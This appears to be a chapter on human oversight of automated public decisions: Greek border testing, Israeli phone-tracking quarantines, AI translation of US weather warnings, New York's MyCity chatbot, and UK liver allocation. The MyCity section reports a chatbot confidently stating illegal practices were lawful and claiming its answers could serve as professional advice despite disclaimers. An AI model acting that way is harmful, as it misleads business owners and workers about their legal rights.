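Even by the designers' figures, most infected travellers got through. Randomly testing one arrival in six would find about one infected traveller in six. The designers' figure for their system is 1.85 times that, or roughly 31 percent. *A data driven reopening*, published by USC Marshall, the business school where two of the designers worked, acknowledges that no screening can find every infected visitor. Greece relied on contact tracing to find others.

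### The decisions that stayed with officials

Greek officials supervised the system without approving each test, so they were over the loop, as defined earlier. They set the system's limits and monitored its estimates and test allocations on a dashboard. They also chose which laboratories would serve which ports. Because officials were reluctant to put a price on a missed infection, the designers gave them a tool that showed how many infections each arrangement was likely to catch.

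Officials also kept control of entry rules for whole countries. Eva's estimates informed "grey-listing", which required travellers from a listed country to show a negative test before entering. Such a rule can disrupt thousands of trips and strain relations with another government, and Eva had no data on either. *Interpretable O.R. for High-stakes Decisions*, a summary of the project, adds that Greece shared the estimates with the European Union.

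Officials need to be able to tell whether an estimate makes sense before they use it in this way. The designers tried gradient boosting, a popular machine-learning method, on two weeks of Eva's data, then added one made-up positive case from one country. The estimate for a second country rose by 504 percent, and the estimate for a third fell by 81 percent. The third country's estimate had been above 3 percent, high enough to prompt talks about its entry rules. An epidemiologist could not have explained either change. Under Eva's method, an extra positive raises the estimate for the traveller's own type and has little effect on the rest, so officials could check a surprising figure against other sources.

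Eva treated people differently according to where they came from. That would need a strong justification if the consequences were serious, but they were mild. Most travellers faced no further screening, and according to USC Marshall, those who did were usually free to enjoy their holiday within 24 hours. The designers also limited the questions on the form. Bastani told Exemplars in Global Health that they did not need a traveller's occupation or itinerary.

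### Quarantine by text message

Brookings' *How Israel’s COVID-19 mass surveillance operation works* describes how Israel identified people to quarantine. The Health Ministry gave each confirmed patient's name, identity number and phone number to the Shin Bet, the domestic security service. The Shin Bet searched for everyone who had been within two metres of the patient for at least 15 minutes during the 14 days before the diagnosis. The ministry then texted those people an order to quarantine.

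The search relied on a secret counter-terrorism database known as "the Tool". For 18 years it had collected phone locations, records of calls and texts, and browsing histories from Israel's telecom companies, but not the content of conversations. The government argued that human contact tracers could not keep up, that patients forgot where they had been, and that people could not name the strangers near them on a bus. A voluntary app would also miss much of the ultra-Orthodox community, where many people do not own smartphones.

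Greece used Eva's scores to select travellers for laboratory tests, and only a positive result justified quarantine. In Israel, a location match led directly to quarantine. If Greece had quarantined travellers on Eva's scores alone, it would have confined 97 uninfected people for every 3 infected ones, even among a traveller type with 3 percent prevalence.

That comparison is a little unfair to Israel, because fifteen minutes beside a known patient is much better evidence of infection than a flight from a particular country. Health services also quarantine contacts knowing that most of them will be healthy. The stronger complaint is that many of the contacts behind Israel's quarantine orders never happened.

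Phone location data was too imprecise for a two-metre rule. Privacy International's *Israel* notes that the data could not distinguish two people in the same room from a customer and a courier on either side of a door. It also matched people on different floors of the same building, according to Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021). Israel Hayom's *Israelis sue government for forcing them into quarantine* (2020) reports that the plaintiffs included a man who said he had been asleep at home on the night he supposedly spent in a room with a patient, and another person who lived in London.

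### How people appealed

The first quarantine orders came with no right of appeal. A law that took effect on July 21, 2020 let people ask the ministry to re-examine the data, and the ministry could then ask the Shin Bet to check again. If the ministry rejected the appeal, it had to give reasons within 24 hours. People had to stay in quarantine while they waited for an answer.

A ministry official told a parliamentary committee that 70,949 people received messages in the first week after Israel renewed the tracking that summer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet’s tracking system*. About a third of them appealed by phone, and the ministry released 54 percent of those who appealed, or about 12,000 people.

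As with the Australian reviews, the success rate is not the error rate. The 12,000 were about 17 percent of everyone who received a message. The true error rate could be higher, because some people could not get through, or lower, because callers facing two weeks indoors had a reason to lie and the ministry may have believed some who did. Verfassungsblog reports that the authorities found about 40 percent of messages unjustified when they examined them.

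The ministry was hard to reach. In The Forward's *Israel employs controversial tracking tool to fight surging COVID*, a woman named Sapir describes spending four hours trying to get through. Her message gave the time of the alleged contact but not the place. She had been on a beach with two friends and then cycling home around that time, and neither friend received an order. The health minister apologised for the backlog and promised more staff, according to Ynetnews' *Israelis to sue state over 'wrongful' virus quarantine orders*.

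There was some reason to withhold the location, since it could identify the patient. But without it, Sapir could not explain why the match was wrong. She might have been on the other side of a wall from the patient, or have lent her phone to someone. A ministry employee could have looked at the location and asked her about it without disclosing it.

Brookings describes no step at which an official examined a match before the message went out. Under the European Data Protection Supervisor's test, decisions made this way are in effect automated, even if a health official's name is on the order. Human review then happens only on appeal, so when people can't get through on a busy phone line, their orders go unreviewed.

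### The Supreme Court's rulings

Israel's Supreme Court first intervened in March 2020, when it said that the tracking must stop unless parliament set up oversight committees within days. In April, the court held in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020) that the emergency had justified the government's decision to use the Shin Bet, but that the government would have to begin passing a law to continue the tracking after April 30. The court also required the Shin Bet to get a journalist's consent before tracing that journalist's contacts, to protect confidential sources.

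The July law let the government authorise tracking only if it had no suitable alternative, for up to 21 days at a time, and the Shin Bet could help only when daily diagnoses exceeded 200. A team of ministers had to examine the need, the privacy regulator had to give an opinion, and a parliamentary committee oversaw renewals. The government still renewed the authorisation 12 times, so the tracking never stopped, according to the Supreme Court of Israel's judgment on a challenge to the law, *בג"ץ 6732/20* (2021).

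In October 2020 the privacy regulator advised ending the blanket tracking and using the Tool only when a patient refused to cooperate with human tracers. The government rejected this advice and later told the court that such a limit could make the Shin Bet look like an enforcement agency, a role the law forbade. It also said that the Tool and human tracers complemented each other.

Meanwhile, the case for blanket tracking had weakened. Israel had tripled its force of human tracers to about 3,000 by October. Early in the pandemic, the Health Ministry had credited the Shin Bet with finding two-thirds of the known sources of infection. By December, surveillance alone accounted for 7 percent of case detection, according to Lincoln Daily News (2021). That share still matters in a large outbreak (350 of every 5,000 cases found), and parliament's lawyers argued that a smaller benefit could still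 save lives. But the government was tracking every patient to achieve this benefit, including those who were willing to talk to a tracer.

On March 1, 2021, the court left the law in place but ruled that the government's decisions to keep using it had been unreasonable and disproportionate. It required clear criteria for any further use. After March 14, the Shin Bet could track only patients who did not cooperate with contact tracers or, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance*, could not remember enough to help them. The privacy regulator had recommended a similar limit more than four months earlier.

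The lead opinion dealt mainly with privacy. The court's president, Esther Hayut, accepted that quarantine restricted people's liberty, but held that the restriction came from other laws, which the petitioners had not challenged. Other judges criticised the inaccurate matches. Still, having separate laws for tracking and quarantine made it easier to treat the tracking as a question about data, even though its most immediate effect on a healthy person was confinement at home.

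The government revived the tracking in November 2021 for carriers of the new Omicron variant. A health official promised that its use would be "surgical", according to Israel Hayom's *Rights groups petition Supreme Court over omicron phone tracking* (2021). The court rejected a petition against it, citing its narrow scope and the uncertainty about the variant. The government soon ended the tracking following a public outcry, according to Israel Hayom's *Controversial omicron phone tracking halted following public outcry* (2021).

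### What a delay costs

The argument against review is that infections grow exponentially during the delay. If infections double every T days, a delay of d days multiplies them by 2^(d/T). With a doubling time of three days, a two-day delay multiplies infections by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, so an outbreak of 1,000 infections grows to about 1,590.

The figure depends heavily on the assumptions. With a doubling time of ten days, the same delay adds about 15 percent. The figure also assumes that every control measure is delayed. If only some contacts wait for a review while everyone else isolates on time, the increase is much smaller.

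A check can also take less than two days. The Israeli government told the court that human tracing began 3 to 7 hours after a diagnosis and took another 4 to 12 hours, or 7 to 19 hours in total. If cases double every three days, they grow by 7 to 20 percent in that time. That growth is still substantial, and it is a good reason to let software find contacts quickly when tracers are overwhelmed. But an official checking one doubtful match has far less to do than a tracer interviewing a patient about two weeks of movements.

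Officials can review a quarantine order after it is sent. If a contact goes into quarantine as soon as the message arrives, a review the next day doesn't increase the spread of the virus, as long as she stays in. If the match was wrong, she spends a day or two in quarantine instead of up to 14. Israel's July law took this approach, and its 24-hour deadline was reasonable, but the ministry didn't have enough people to answer the phone.

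The ministry could have found enough staff to review appeals faster. A third of 70,949 people is about 23,600 appeals in a week, or 3,400 a day. At ten minutes each, about 75 full-time staff could have handled them. Even at half an hour each, the ministry would have needed about 225 people, far fewer than the tracers it employed by October. If faster review had saved each of the 12,000 people only five days, it would have prevented 60,000 days of needless confinement.

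Quick review risks releasing someone who is infected. A test on the first day is not enough to prevent this, because someone infected recently may still test negative. The reviewer has to decide whether the contact took place, which requires the location data and some idea of its accuracy. The ministry could also count how many people tested positive after release and, if the number was high, tighten its criteria within days.

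Decisions about whole populations need a different kind of oversight, because one traveller's appeal cannot fix a bad entry rule. Greek officials could look at new estimates every day, and could have agreed in advance what level would trigger a discussion. An early expiry date also limits the harm a bad rule can do, but Israel's 21-day limit did little good on its own because the government kept renewing the authorisation. Renewal works as a check only if officials have to show what the measure has achieved since the last renewal and how many people it has wrongly confined.

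Some checks are quick enough to run before an order goes out. The ministry could have sent matches from apartment blocks to a human tracer first, since the Tool could not distinguish between floors, and issued orders for clearer matches immediately. An automated search of border records might have prevented the order against the plaintiff in London without a human reviewer.

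## Risk communication: weather warnings, health advice and official chatbots

Risk communication means telling the public about a danger and what to do about it. A person can appeal a mistaken quarantine order, but a mistranslated tornado warning reaches a whole town at once, and the tornado has passed by the time anyone could complain. Agencies now use generative AI for some of this work, so officials have to decide which messages a person must check first and which ones software can publish by itself.

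### Why the US Weather Service automated its translations

About 26 million people in the United States have a limited ability to understand English, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Weather Safety* (2026). The National Weather Service has long written most of its warnings in English only. A literal translation can fail to convey the danger, as happened with a 1987 tornado in Saragosa, Texas, described in Yoksoulian's *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings* (2026). The usual Spanish word for a warning, "aviso", can sound more like advice.

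For years, bilingual forecasters at the National Weather Service translated warnings on top of their normal duties. The agency began testing AI translation in 2021 and later hired LILT, a company whose software learns from translators' corrections. By December 2025, the National Hurricane Center and about a quarter of local forecast offices were taking part. GAO counted five languages: Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026), a poster by the program's developers, gives a figure of up to 12.

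### Approving each message

The agency first tried LILT's software in a nine-month pilot at its office in San Juan, Puerto Rico, which had translated weather products for decades. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the pilot worked. The agency's system sent each English hurricane bulletin to LILT, and the AI drafted a translation. A forecaster corrected the draft, and after each correction the model revised the rest of the sentence to fit. Secondary reviewers refined the text and marked each sentence as reviewed. Forecasters then had one hour to make further edits before the system published the bulletin automatically.

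The forecaster who worked through the draft was in the loop, but forecasters seem to have been only on the loop during the final hour before automatic publication.

The software saved each translated sentence that a person had approved and reused it whenever the same English sentence came up, so forecasters had to deal only with new sentences. This cut the time needed to translate a public hurricane advisory from 45–60 minutes to 5–7 minutes by 2023.

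That year the model reached 99 percent on LILT's accuracy score, which measures how closely the model's suggestions match the text after a person has edited it. The score rises when the model improves, but it would also rise if tired forecasters stopped correcting its mistakes, so it can't show on its own that the translations are right. A better test would be to have translators who haven't seen the AI's draft judge a sample of the published bulletins.

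### Publishing first and checking afterwards

AI translations of urgent warnings skip the approval step, so nobody reads them before they are published. According to the National Weather Service's *NWS Product Translations*, an office issues a warning in English, the AI translates it, and the translation appears online in near real time. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that this takes about a minute. The software reuses approved sentences where it can and generates the rest.

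Later, as a check, a separate model with no special training on weather translates the text back into English, and scoring software compares the result with the original. A dashboard then shows staff which languages and types of warning need work. Readers can also give a translation a thumbs-down, which sends it to a human reviewer.

Translating back into English lets a forecaster who speaks no Vietnamese notice that a sentence is missing. Translation quality scores are less reliable. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues use the title "Tropical Weather Outlook" as an example. The AI's Spanish version was identical to the one a human translator preferred, but its French version differed from the preferred one and came back into English as "Tropical weather forecast". The French still scored better on four of the five measures because its wording happened to be closer to the English. The example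 is deliberately short, which distorts some of the measures, but warnings also contain many short phrases.

MeriTalk reports that Weather Service officials and outside groups told GAO the programme needs human review of translations to ensure accuracy. Smart Cities Dive reports that officials from two regional offices told GAO that only AI could translate the agency's products effectively in real time. These views are compatible, since a person can review a translation after it goes out.

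### Approving templates in advance

A template is a message that people write, translate and approve before any emergency, with blanks for the details. The Weather Service already uses templates for the Spanish alerts it sends to mobile phones, partly because the phone networks cannot carry some accented characters.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, is extending this approach. Its *Wireless Emergency Alerts and the Emergency Alert System* (2026) requires phone companies to support templates in English and the next 13 most common languages. The templates cover 18 kinds of emergency and have blanks for the agency's name, the location, the time the danger should end and an optional web link. An official picks the template and fills in the blanks. Each phone shows the version in its owner's language, followed by the English, or only the English if no template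 exists in that language. Phone companies have until June 12, 2028 to comply, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Sets Compliance Deadline* (2026).

Translators can spend weeks on a template because they work on it before a storm approaches. But the template has no room for information its writers did not foresee. If a flood has washed out the bridge on the usual evacuation route, an official cannot use the template's four blanks to tell people which road to take instead. The official can put the directions on a linked web page, but someone still has to translate that page.

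### When minutes matter

Suppose a tornado will reach a town 12 minutes after the English warning, and families need eight minutes to get to shelter. An automatic Spanish translation that takes one minute leaves Spanish-speaking families 11 minutes. If a forecaster then spends five minutes checking the draft, they have six, which is too few to reach shelter. Even if one automatic translation in 20 were bad enough to mislead everyone who read it, the other 19 would still arrive in time, while no reviewed translation would.

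When a hurricane is two days away, a five-minute check uses almost none of the available time, and a wrong evacuation zone could send thousands of people to the wrong place. The decision to require a check should therefore depend on how much of the available time it would use.

| Arrangement | Delay before the public sees the message | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each message | Minutes, if a qualified reviewer is on duty | Reviewers may be absent or hurried | Hurricane advisories, most health advice |
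| Approving templates in advance | Almost none | No room for unexpected details | Tornado and flash-flood alerts |
| Monitoring live output | About a minute for a translation, seconds for a chatbot | The public sees errors before staff do | Urgent text that no template covers |

An agency can combine templates, automatic translation and human review. For a tornado, it could send the template at once, publish the automatic translation of the full warning a minute later, and have a bilingual forecaster immediately read that translation and correct any errors. Small offices often have no bilingual forecaster, but a national on-call team could cover all of them.

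Health advice usually allows more time than a weather warning. A boil-water notice can follow a template because only the district and dates change. Advice on who should take a new medicine, and how much, needs a clinician's approval each time, because a wrong dose can injure people and an hour's delay rarely does.

Some translation errors are much worse than others. A clumsy translation still works if people understand that they should go to the basement. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues point out that omissions are more dangerous, because the text can read smoothly with a sentence missing. If the missing sentence is the instruction to leave home, a Spanish speaker may be worse off than with no translation, since she might otherwise have asked a neighbour what the English warning meant.

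When an agency withholds an official translation, people will often use whatever machine translation tool is on their phone. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook automatically translated a correct Spanish post by the Hurricane Center into English and rendered the term for storm surge as "cyclonic dizziness". A model trained on weather terms is likely to do better, even without a reviewer.

### How the translations stopped in 2025

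The translation programme's biggest failure so far was an interruption caused by a lapsed contract, not by inaccurate translations. The contract with LILT expired in March 2025, and the Weather Service took about three weeks to sign a new one, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026). MeriTalk attributes the delay to a new policy that required the Commerce Department to review every contract over $100,000 at the Weather Service's parent agency. On April 24, the parent agency announced that it had reinstated the contract and expected translations to return by April 28, according to Eos' *Weather alert translations on hold until further notice* (2025).

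In the meantime, broadcasters who had relied on the translations had to produce their own, according to PBS's *National Weather Service pauses severe weather alerts in Spanish and other languages*. The emergency management office in King County, Washington, also depended on the translations, and state law requires warnings to reach certain groups with limited English. Officials spent weeks reviewing the contract for this service, whose warnings were too urgent to hold for even a minute of review. The government could have avoided the gap by extending the old contract until the contract review was finished.

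The new contract cut the annual payment from about $1 million to $600,000 and left the agency with limited ability to improve its models. This weakens the checks after publication, because a dashboard that shows a fault in the Vietnamese flood warnings is of little use if the agency cannot pay to retrain the model. GAO recommended a new plan with measurable goals and a statement of the resources needed, and the agency agreed.

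### A forecast map with invented towns

In January 2026, the Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho. The map included two towns that do not exist, giving "Orangeotild" a 10 percent chance of high winds and showing "Whata Bod" outside the worst of them. Mellen reports in *'Whata Bod'* that the agency confirmed a local office had used generative AI to make the base map. The office deleted the post the following Monday, the day *The Washington Post* asked about it. The previous November, the office in Rapid City, South Dakota, had posted an image with misspelled place names and the logo of Google's Gemini, though the agency did not confirm that AI had made it.

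The translation system had years of training on weather text, a glossary and quality scores, but the map had no comparable safeguards. The agency did not prohibit AI for public material, though its use was uncommon. A human check would have been easy, because anyone who knew the area could have spotted the error in seconds and the forecast of mild wind was not urgent. A map template would have prevented the error, because Idaho's towns do not change between forecasts.

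The error probably harmed no one, but it may damage public trust. Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Mellen that errors like this could make people distrust other uses of AI that work differently, such as weather forecasting models.

### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024, journalists at The Markup and THE CITY tested it with questions about labour law, consumer rights and housing. It answered that businesses could take a share of their workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in the city, with rare exceptions for vouchers. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

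The page already had a warning that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". After the investigation, the city described the chatbot more prominently as a beta product, told users to double-check its answers using the links provided, and added, "Do not use its responses as legal or professional advice." But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether she could use it for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

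Engadget's *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024) reports that the city's technology office argued that the label was clear and that the site had given thousands of people accurate answers. That may be true, but the label left users to check the answers themselves. A café owner who has to read the city's rules to do that might as well start with the rules. And a user who is confidently told that a boss can legally share in workers' tips has no particular reason to doubt it.

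Users read a live chatbot's answers as soon as the model generates them, so staff can only review the records later, then change the source material or block a topic. Testing the system in advance is also hard, because the same question can produce different answers. When reporters twice repeated a tenant lawyer's question about withholding rent, both answers differed sharply from the one he had received.

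The need for speed justifies this risk in a tornado, but a business owner can usually wait a day to find out whether she may refuse cash. City lawyers could have written fixed answers to the most common legal questions, as with the emergency templates, and had the chatbot refer unusual ones to staff. The chatbot could still have written its own answers to questions about opening hours and where to find a form.

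Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot running and promised to fix it. The city improved some answers and appeared to limit which questions the chatbot would take. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and named it as a possible saving, putting its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by February 4. Throughout the 22 months after the first investigation, city officials were on the loop and could have switched the chatbot off. They knew about the errors but chose to add warnings instead.

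### When EU law requires an AI label

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or manipulate text that they publish to inform the public on a matter of public interest. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, no label is necessary if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it.

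The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on these duties in July. "Public interest" is broad and includes public administration and public health, according to *EU AI Act update*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The exemption for text reviewed by a person is narrower. A cursory check does not qualify, and text loses the exemption if AI materially changes it after a person has signed it off. If AI software rewrote a contaminated-water notice for social media after a health official had approved it, the agency would have to label the new version or review it again.

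It is less clear whether AI translations need a label. Ecovis' *AI made it?*, an advisory firm's guide, lists AI translation among the outputs that need no marking. However, it treats the visible label on public-interest text as a separate duty, and warns that meeting one duty does not satisfy another. A European weather service that publishes automatic translations would be wise to label them until this is settled.

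The rule lets agencies either have someone take responsibility for the text or tell readers that AI produced it. This choice is reasonable, but it also gives agencies a reason to exaggerate their reviews. An official who approves 60 health notices in an afternoon may spare the agency from labelling them without having read any properly. Ecovis advises organisations relying on the exception to document both the review and the editorial responsibility. A record of how long each review took and what the reviewer changed would help an auditor tell whether the review was real.

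Emergencies also pose a difficulty, because the messages sent too urgently for review are the ones that will carry the disclosure label, and readers most need to act on those messages without hesitating.

### What a label does to the reader

*Mas Allá de las Palabras*, Gaviria Pabon's dissertation at the University of Oklahoma, combined a survey experiment with interviews. The experiment examined how Spanish speakers rated AI translations of tropical weather alerts, and how those ratings affected whether they understood the alert, believed it, thought it applied to them, and felt able to protect themselves.

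That design concerns translation quality. To isolate the effect of a label, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see the same alert with or without it. Some alerts would also need to contain errors, because a label that makes people more cautious about trusting an alert helps them if the alert is wrong but harms them if it is right.

Whether a label does more good than harm depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose, using invented rates, that a label leads 3 percent of readers to ignore a correct message and 50 percent to catch an incorrect one. If 1 percent of messages are wrong, then among 10,000 readers the label causes 297 to ignore good advice and saves 50 from bad advice. If 20 percent are wrong, those numbers become 240 and 1,000. The harm and benefit are equal when about 6 percent of messages are wrong, assuming that both kinds of mistake do the same damage.

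On those figures, a label would suit an unreliable chatbot but could do more harm than good on a well-tested tornado warning. Even with a label, readers can catch an error only if they have something to compare the message with. The Weather Service's translations carry a notice that they may contain omissions and errors, and that in case of doubt "the English text is always the authorized version". This does not help someone who cannot read English. A phone line with an interpreter, or a map of the danger area that needs no translation, would give that person a way to check.

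## Resource allocation: matching donated livers to patients in the United Kingdom

A donated liver usually helps one patient, and everyone else has to wait for another. About 700 people were on the UK waiting list in 2023, and 69 had died waiting for a transplant in the previous year, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, ranks most of these patients with a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. A surgeon can turn down a liver assigned to her patient by the formula but cannot claim one assigned to someone else's.

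### How the score works

Until 2018, most livers went first to the transplant centre in whose zone the donor had died, and doctors there chose the patient they thought needed it most. A patient's chances therefore depended partly on where they lived. The National Liver Offering Scheme, which began on March 20, 2018, replaced this with a single national list for livers from brain-dead donors. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared three ways of ranking patients: by need, by how well they would do after a transplant, and by benefit (the difference a transplant would make). In the simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most years of life overall.

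The score uses 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). The patient facts include age, type of disease, several blood test results and, for people with liver cancer, the number and size of the tumours. The donor facts include age, cause of death and diabetes. Hospitals must keep sending new test results, because an out-of-date result can put a patient in the wrong place on the list.

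Two statistical models turn these facts into predictions. One estimates how likely the patient is to be alive on each future day without a transplant, and the other does the same for a transplant with this particular liver. Adding up the daily probabilities gives an expected number of days alive, and the score is the difference:

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

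Both counts stop after five years, so neither can exceed 1,826 days. Someone who would live another 40 years with a new liver gets no more credit than someone who would live exactly five. The developers chose five years because they had good data for that period and not for a longer one, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

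### A worked example

Suppose two patients are suitable for the same liver. All the numbers are invented.

| | Patient A, aged 30 | Patient B, aged 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years alive, of the next five, without a transplant | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Expected years alive, of the next five, with this liver | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Gain that the score counts | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Gain over a whole lifetime | 20 | 10 |

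B ranks first, although A would gain twice as many years over a lifetime.

This does not prove that A should get the liver, because A may survive long enough to get the next one. If each patient's risk of death stays constant, the figures in the table imply that A has about a 14 percent chance of dying within a year on the list, and B about 36 percent. If B goes first and A gets a liver a year later, the expected loss is 14 percent of A's 20 years, or 2.8 years. If A goes first and B waits a year, the expected loss is 36 percent of B's 10 years, or 3.6 years. So giving B the liver is the better choice even when whole lifetimes count.

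However, another patient like B may join the list next year. If A has to wait two years, A's chance of dying rises to 26 percent and the expected loss to 5.2 years, so treating A first would have been better. The software calculates new scores for each liver and gives A no credit for the patients who have already gone ahead.

### The effect on younger patients

A patient group warned about the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It argued that the limit would understate how much younger people would benefit, and that the model did not account for how many more years they lose if they die. BBC News reported that by 2023, younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

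In 2024, researchers used synthetic data and records from Scotland's liver transplant unit in Edinburgh to model how age affects a patient's score. The unit had complete records for 1,808 patients who were ill enough to join the waiting list. UKELD is the standard British measure of liver disease severity.

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Median severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Median predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
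| Median predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Median score | 706 | 1,317 |
| Range of the middle half of scores | 411–1,095 | 1,116–1,436 |

Three-quarters of the younger patients scored below 1,095, while three-quarters of the older ones scored above 1,116. Almost all of the gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Predicted survival with one is nearly the same for both groups, because the model counts only the first five years and most people live for most of that time. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mainly measures need, even though its designers justified it as a measure of benefit.

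Age probably makes the same liver disease more dangerous, so some of the difference in predicted survival is likely real. The new scheme also evened out death rates across age groups. But the waiting-list records may exaggerate the difference. For example, if doctors tended to find livers quickly for the sickest young patients, those patients would have left the list early, and the records of those who stayed would make waiting look safer for young patients than it is.

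Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that it was impossible for anyone under 45 to score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh results show a slightly less absolute barrier. Many younger patients would need a UKELD score above 60, which indicates very severe disease, to have a good chance of an offer, while some older patients could have a good chance with a score below 49, the minimum for joining the list.

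### The effect on patients with cancer

The first version of the score also handled liver cancer in a way that made no medical sense. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, added cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease. The simulated patients' chances of being offered a liver fell, because the model predicted that they would live longer without a transplant if they had cancer. Adding a small tumour roughly doubled their predicted survival.

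This probably happened because the developers built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different groups of people. Those with cancer may have been younger or had healthier livers. Each model could look reasonable by itself, and the absurd result appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both.

In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got a liver through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as other patients to leave the list because they had died or become too ill for a transplant (95 percent confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

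Giving cancer patients lower priority can be reasonable. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, which used American data, found that patients without cancer were likely to gain more from a transplant because their livers were working less well. This is a reason to rank a cancer patient with a fairly healthy liver below someone whose liver is failing, but it does not justify moving a patient down the list for developing a tumour.

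Correcting the model took years. Statisticians got unexpected results when they tried to update it, according to *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a paper by NHS Blood and Transplant for the Liver Advisory Group, the specialist committee that oversees the rules. The new estimates took effect in October 2022. In April 2025, seven patient organisations were still asking whether the change had helped people with cancer, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often appears in early adulthood.

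### Whether the scheme saves lives

Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years. Patients also lived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. Several of these researchers had helped develop the scheme.

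Later figures are less impressive. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Under the scheme, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent depending on the year, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. At least one year was therefore no better than before, possibly in part because of the pandemic, when several centres closed temporarily.

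It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the formula. The agency introduced the score and the national list on the same day, and Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the list may explain some of it, since it let livers reach very ill patients in areas that previously had too few. A national list ranked by a simpler measure of severity might have done nearly as well. The scheme does make the seven transplant centres more consistent, because a patient in Leeds and an identical one in London now get the same score for the same liver.

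### What doctors can decide

The score is used only after the liver has been offered to more urgent patients. Staff at NHS Blood and Transplant first offer it to people on the super-urgent list, in order of blood group and time since registration. They then offer it to children with a rare liver cancer, people whose chronic disease has suddenly become acute, and people who need another organ at the same time. If the liver can be split, they offer the left part first to children and small adults.

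The software then chooses at random how to rank patients. It has a 90% chance of using the score and a 10% chance of offering the liver to people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, who rank by waiting time. The agency reserves this 10% share because the score would not reflect these patients' suffering, and it bases the share on how many of them join the list.

The offer is for a named patient, and the surgeon has 45 minutes to reply. She may decline because the liver is damaged or a poor match. Refusals are common. Patients who got named offers had a median of two, and 69 people had 11 or more. When she declines, the agency offers the liver to the next patient on the list, who may be at another hospital. If surgeons decline it for seven named patients in a row because of a problem with the donor or the organ, the agency offers it to every centre at once. The centre that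 gets it can choose any suitable patient.

Centres also choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, which the national score does not cover. The two routes by which centres choose recipients accounted for about 2,500 of the 6,600 transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years, or more than a third. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft review of the scheme, calls the route for livers from stopped-heart donors a "lifeline" because doctors can use it to help patients whom the score disadvantages. But these livers are about twice as likely to fail, so a young patient who gets one to make up for a fault in the formula accepts a greater risk.

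In exceptional cases, a national panel can let a patient who does not meet the usual criteria join the list, but its approval does not move them up the ranking.

### The argument over overrides

Suppose A's surgeon could move her patient above B. B would then lose a liver, whereas if an Australian aged care assessor raised someone's funding, the cost would be spread across a budget. A's surgeon knows A well but has never met B, and B's surgeon isn't there to object. If every surgeon had this power, livers would tend to go to the patients with the most insistent doctors. A doctor deciding who gets the last intensive-care bed is better placed to choose, because she can usually examine everyone who needs it.

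This is a good argument against letting one surgeon decide alone. But it does not rule out overrides, since following the score also helps one patient at another's expense. An override should be judged by whether it corrects a mistake. Suppose A has a complication that the 16 facts don't cover, and will live for one more year without a transplant instead of 3.5. A's gain within five years is then 3.7 years, compared with B's 2.2, so moving A up would add 1.5 years overall. If the surgeon is wrong about the complication, moving A up loses one year overall. On these numbers, overrides do more good than harm if the surgeons who ask for them are right more than 40 percent of the time. However, that assumes the score is accurate for B, who may also have a complication.

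The rules for super-urgent patients already deal with this problem. A surgeon who wants to take a liver out of turn must first talk to the surgeons whose patients rank higher. That works because the super-urgent list is short, but nobody could consult the doctors of several hundred patients in 45 minutes. A panel could instead hear A's case before any liver became available, compare it with similar cases and adjust A's priority.

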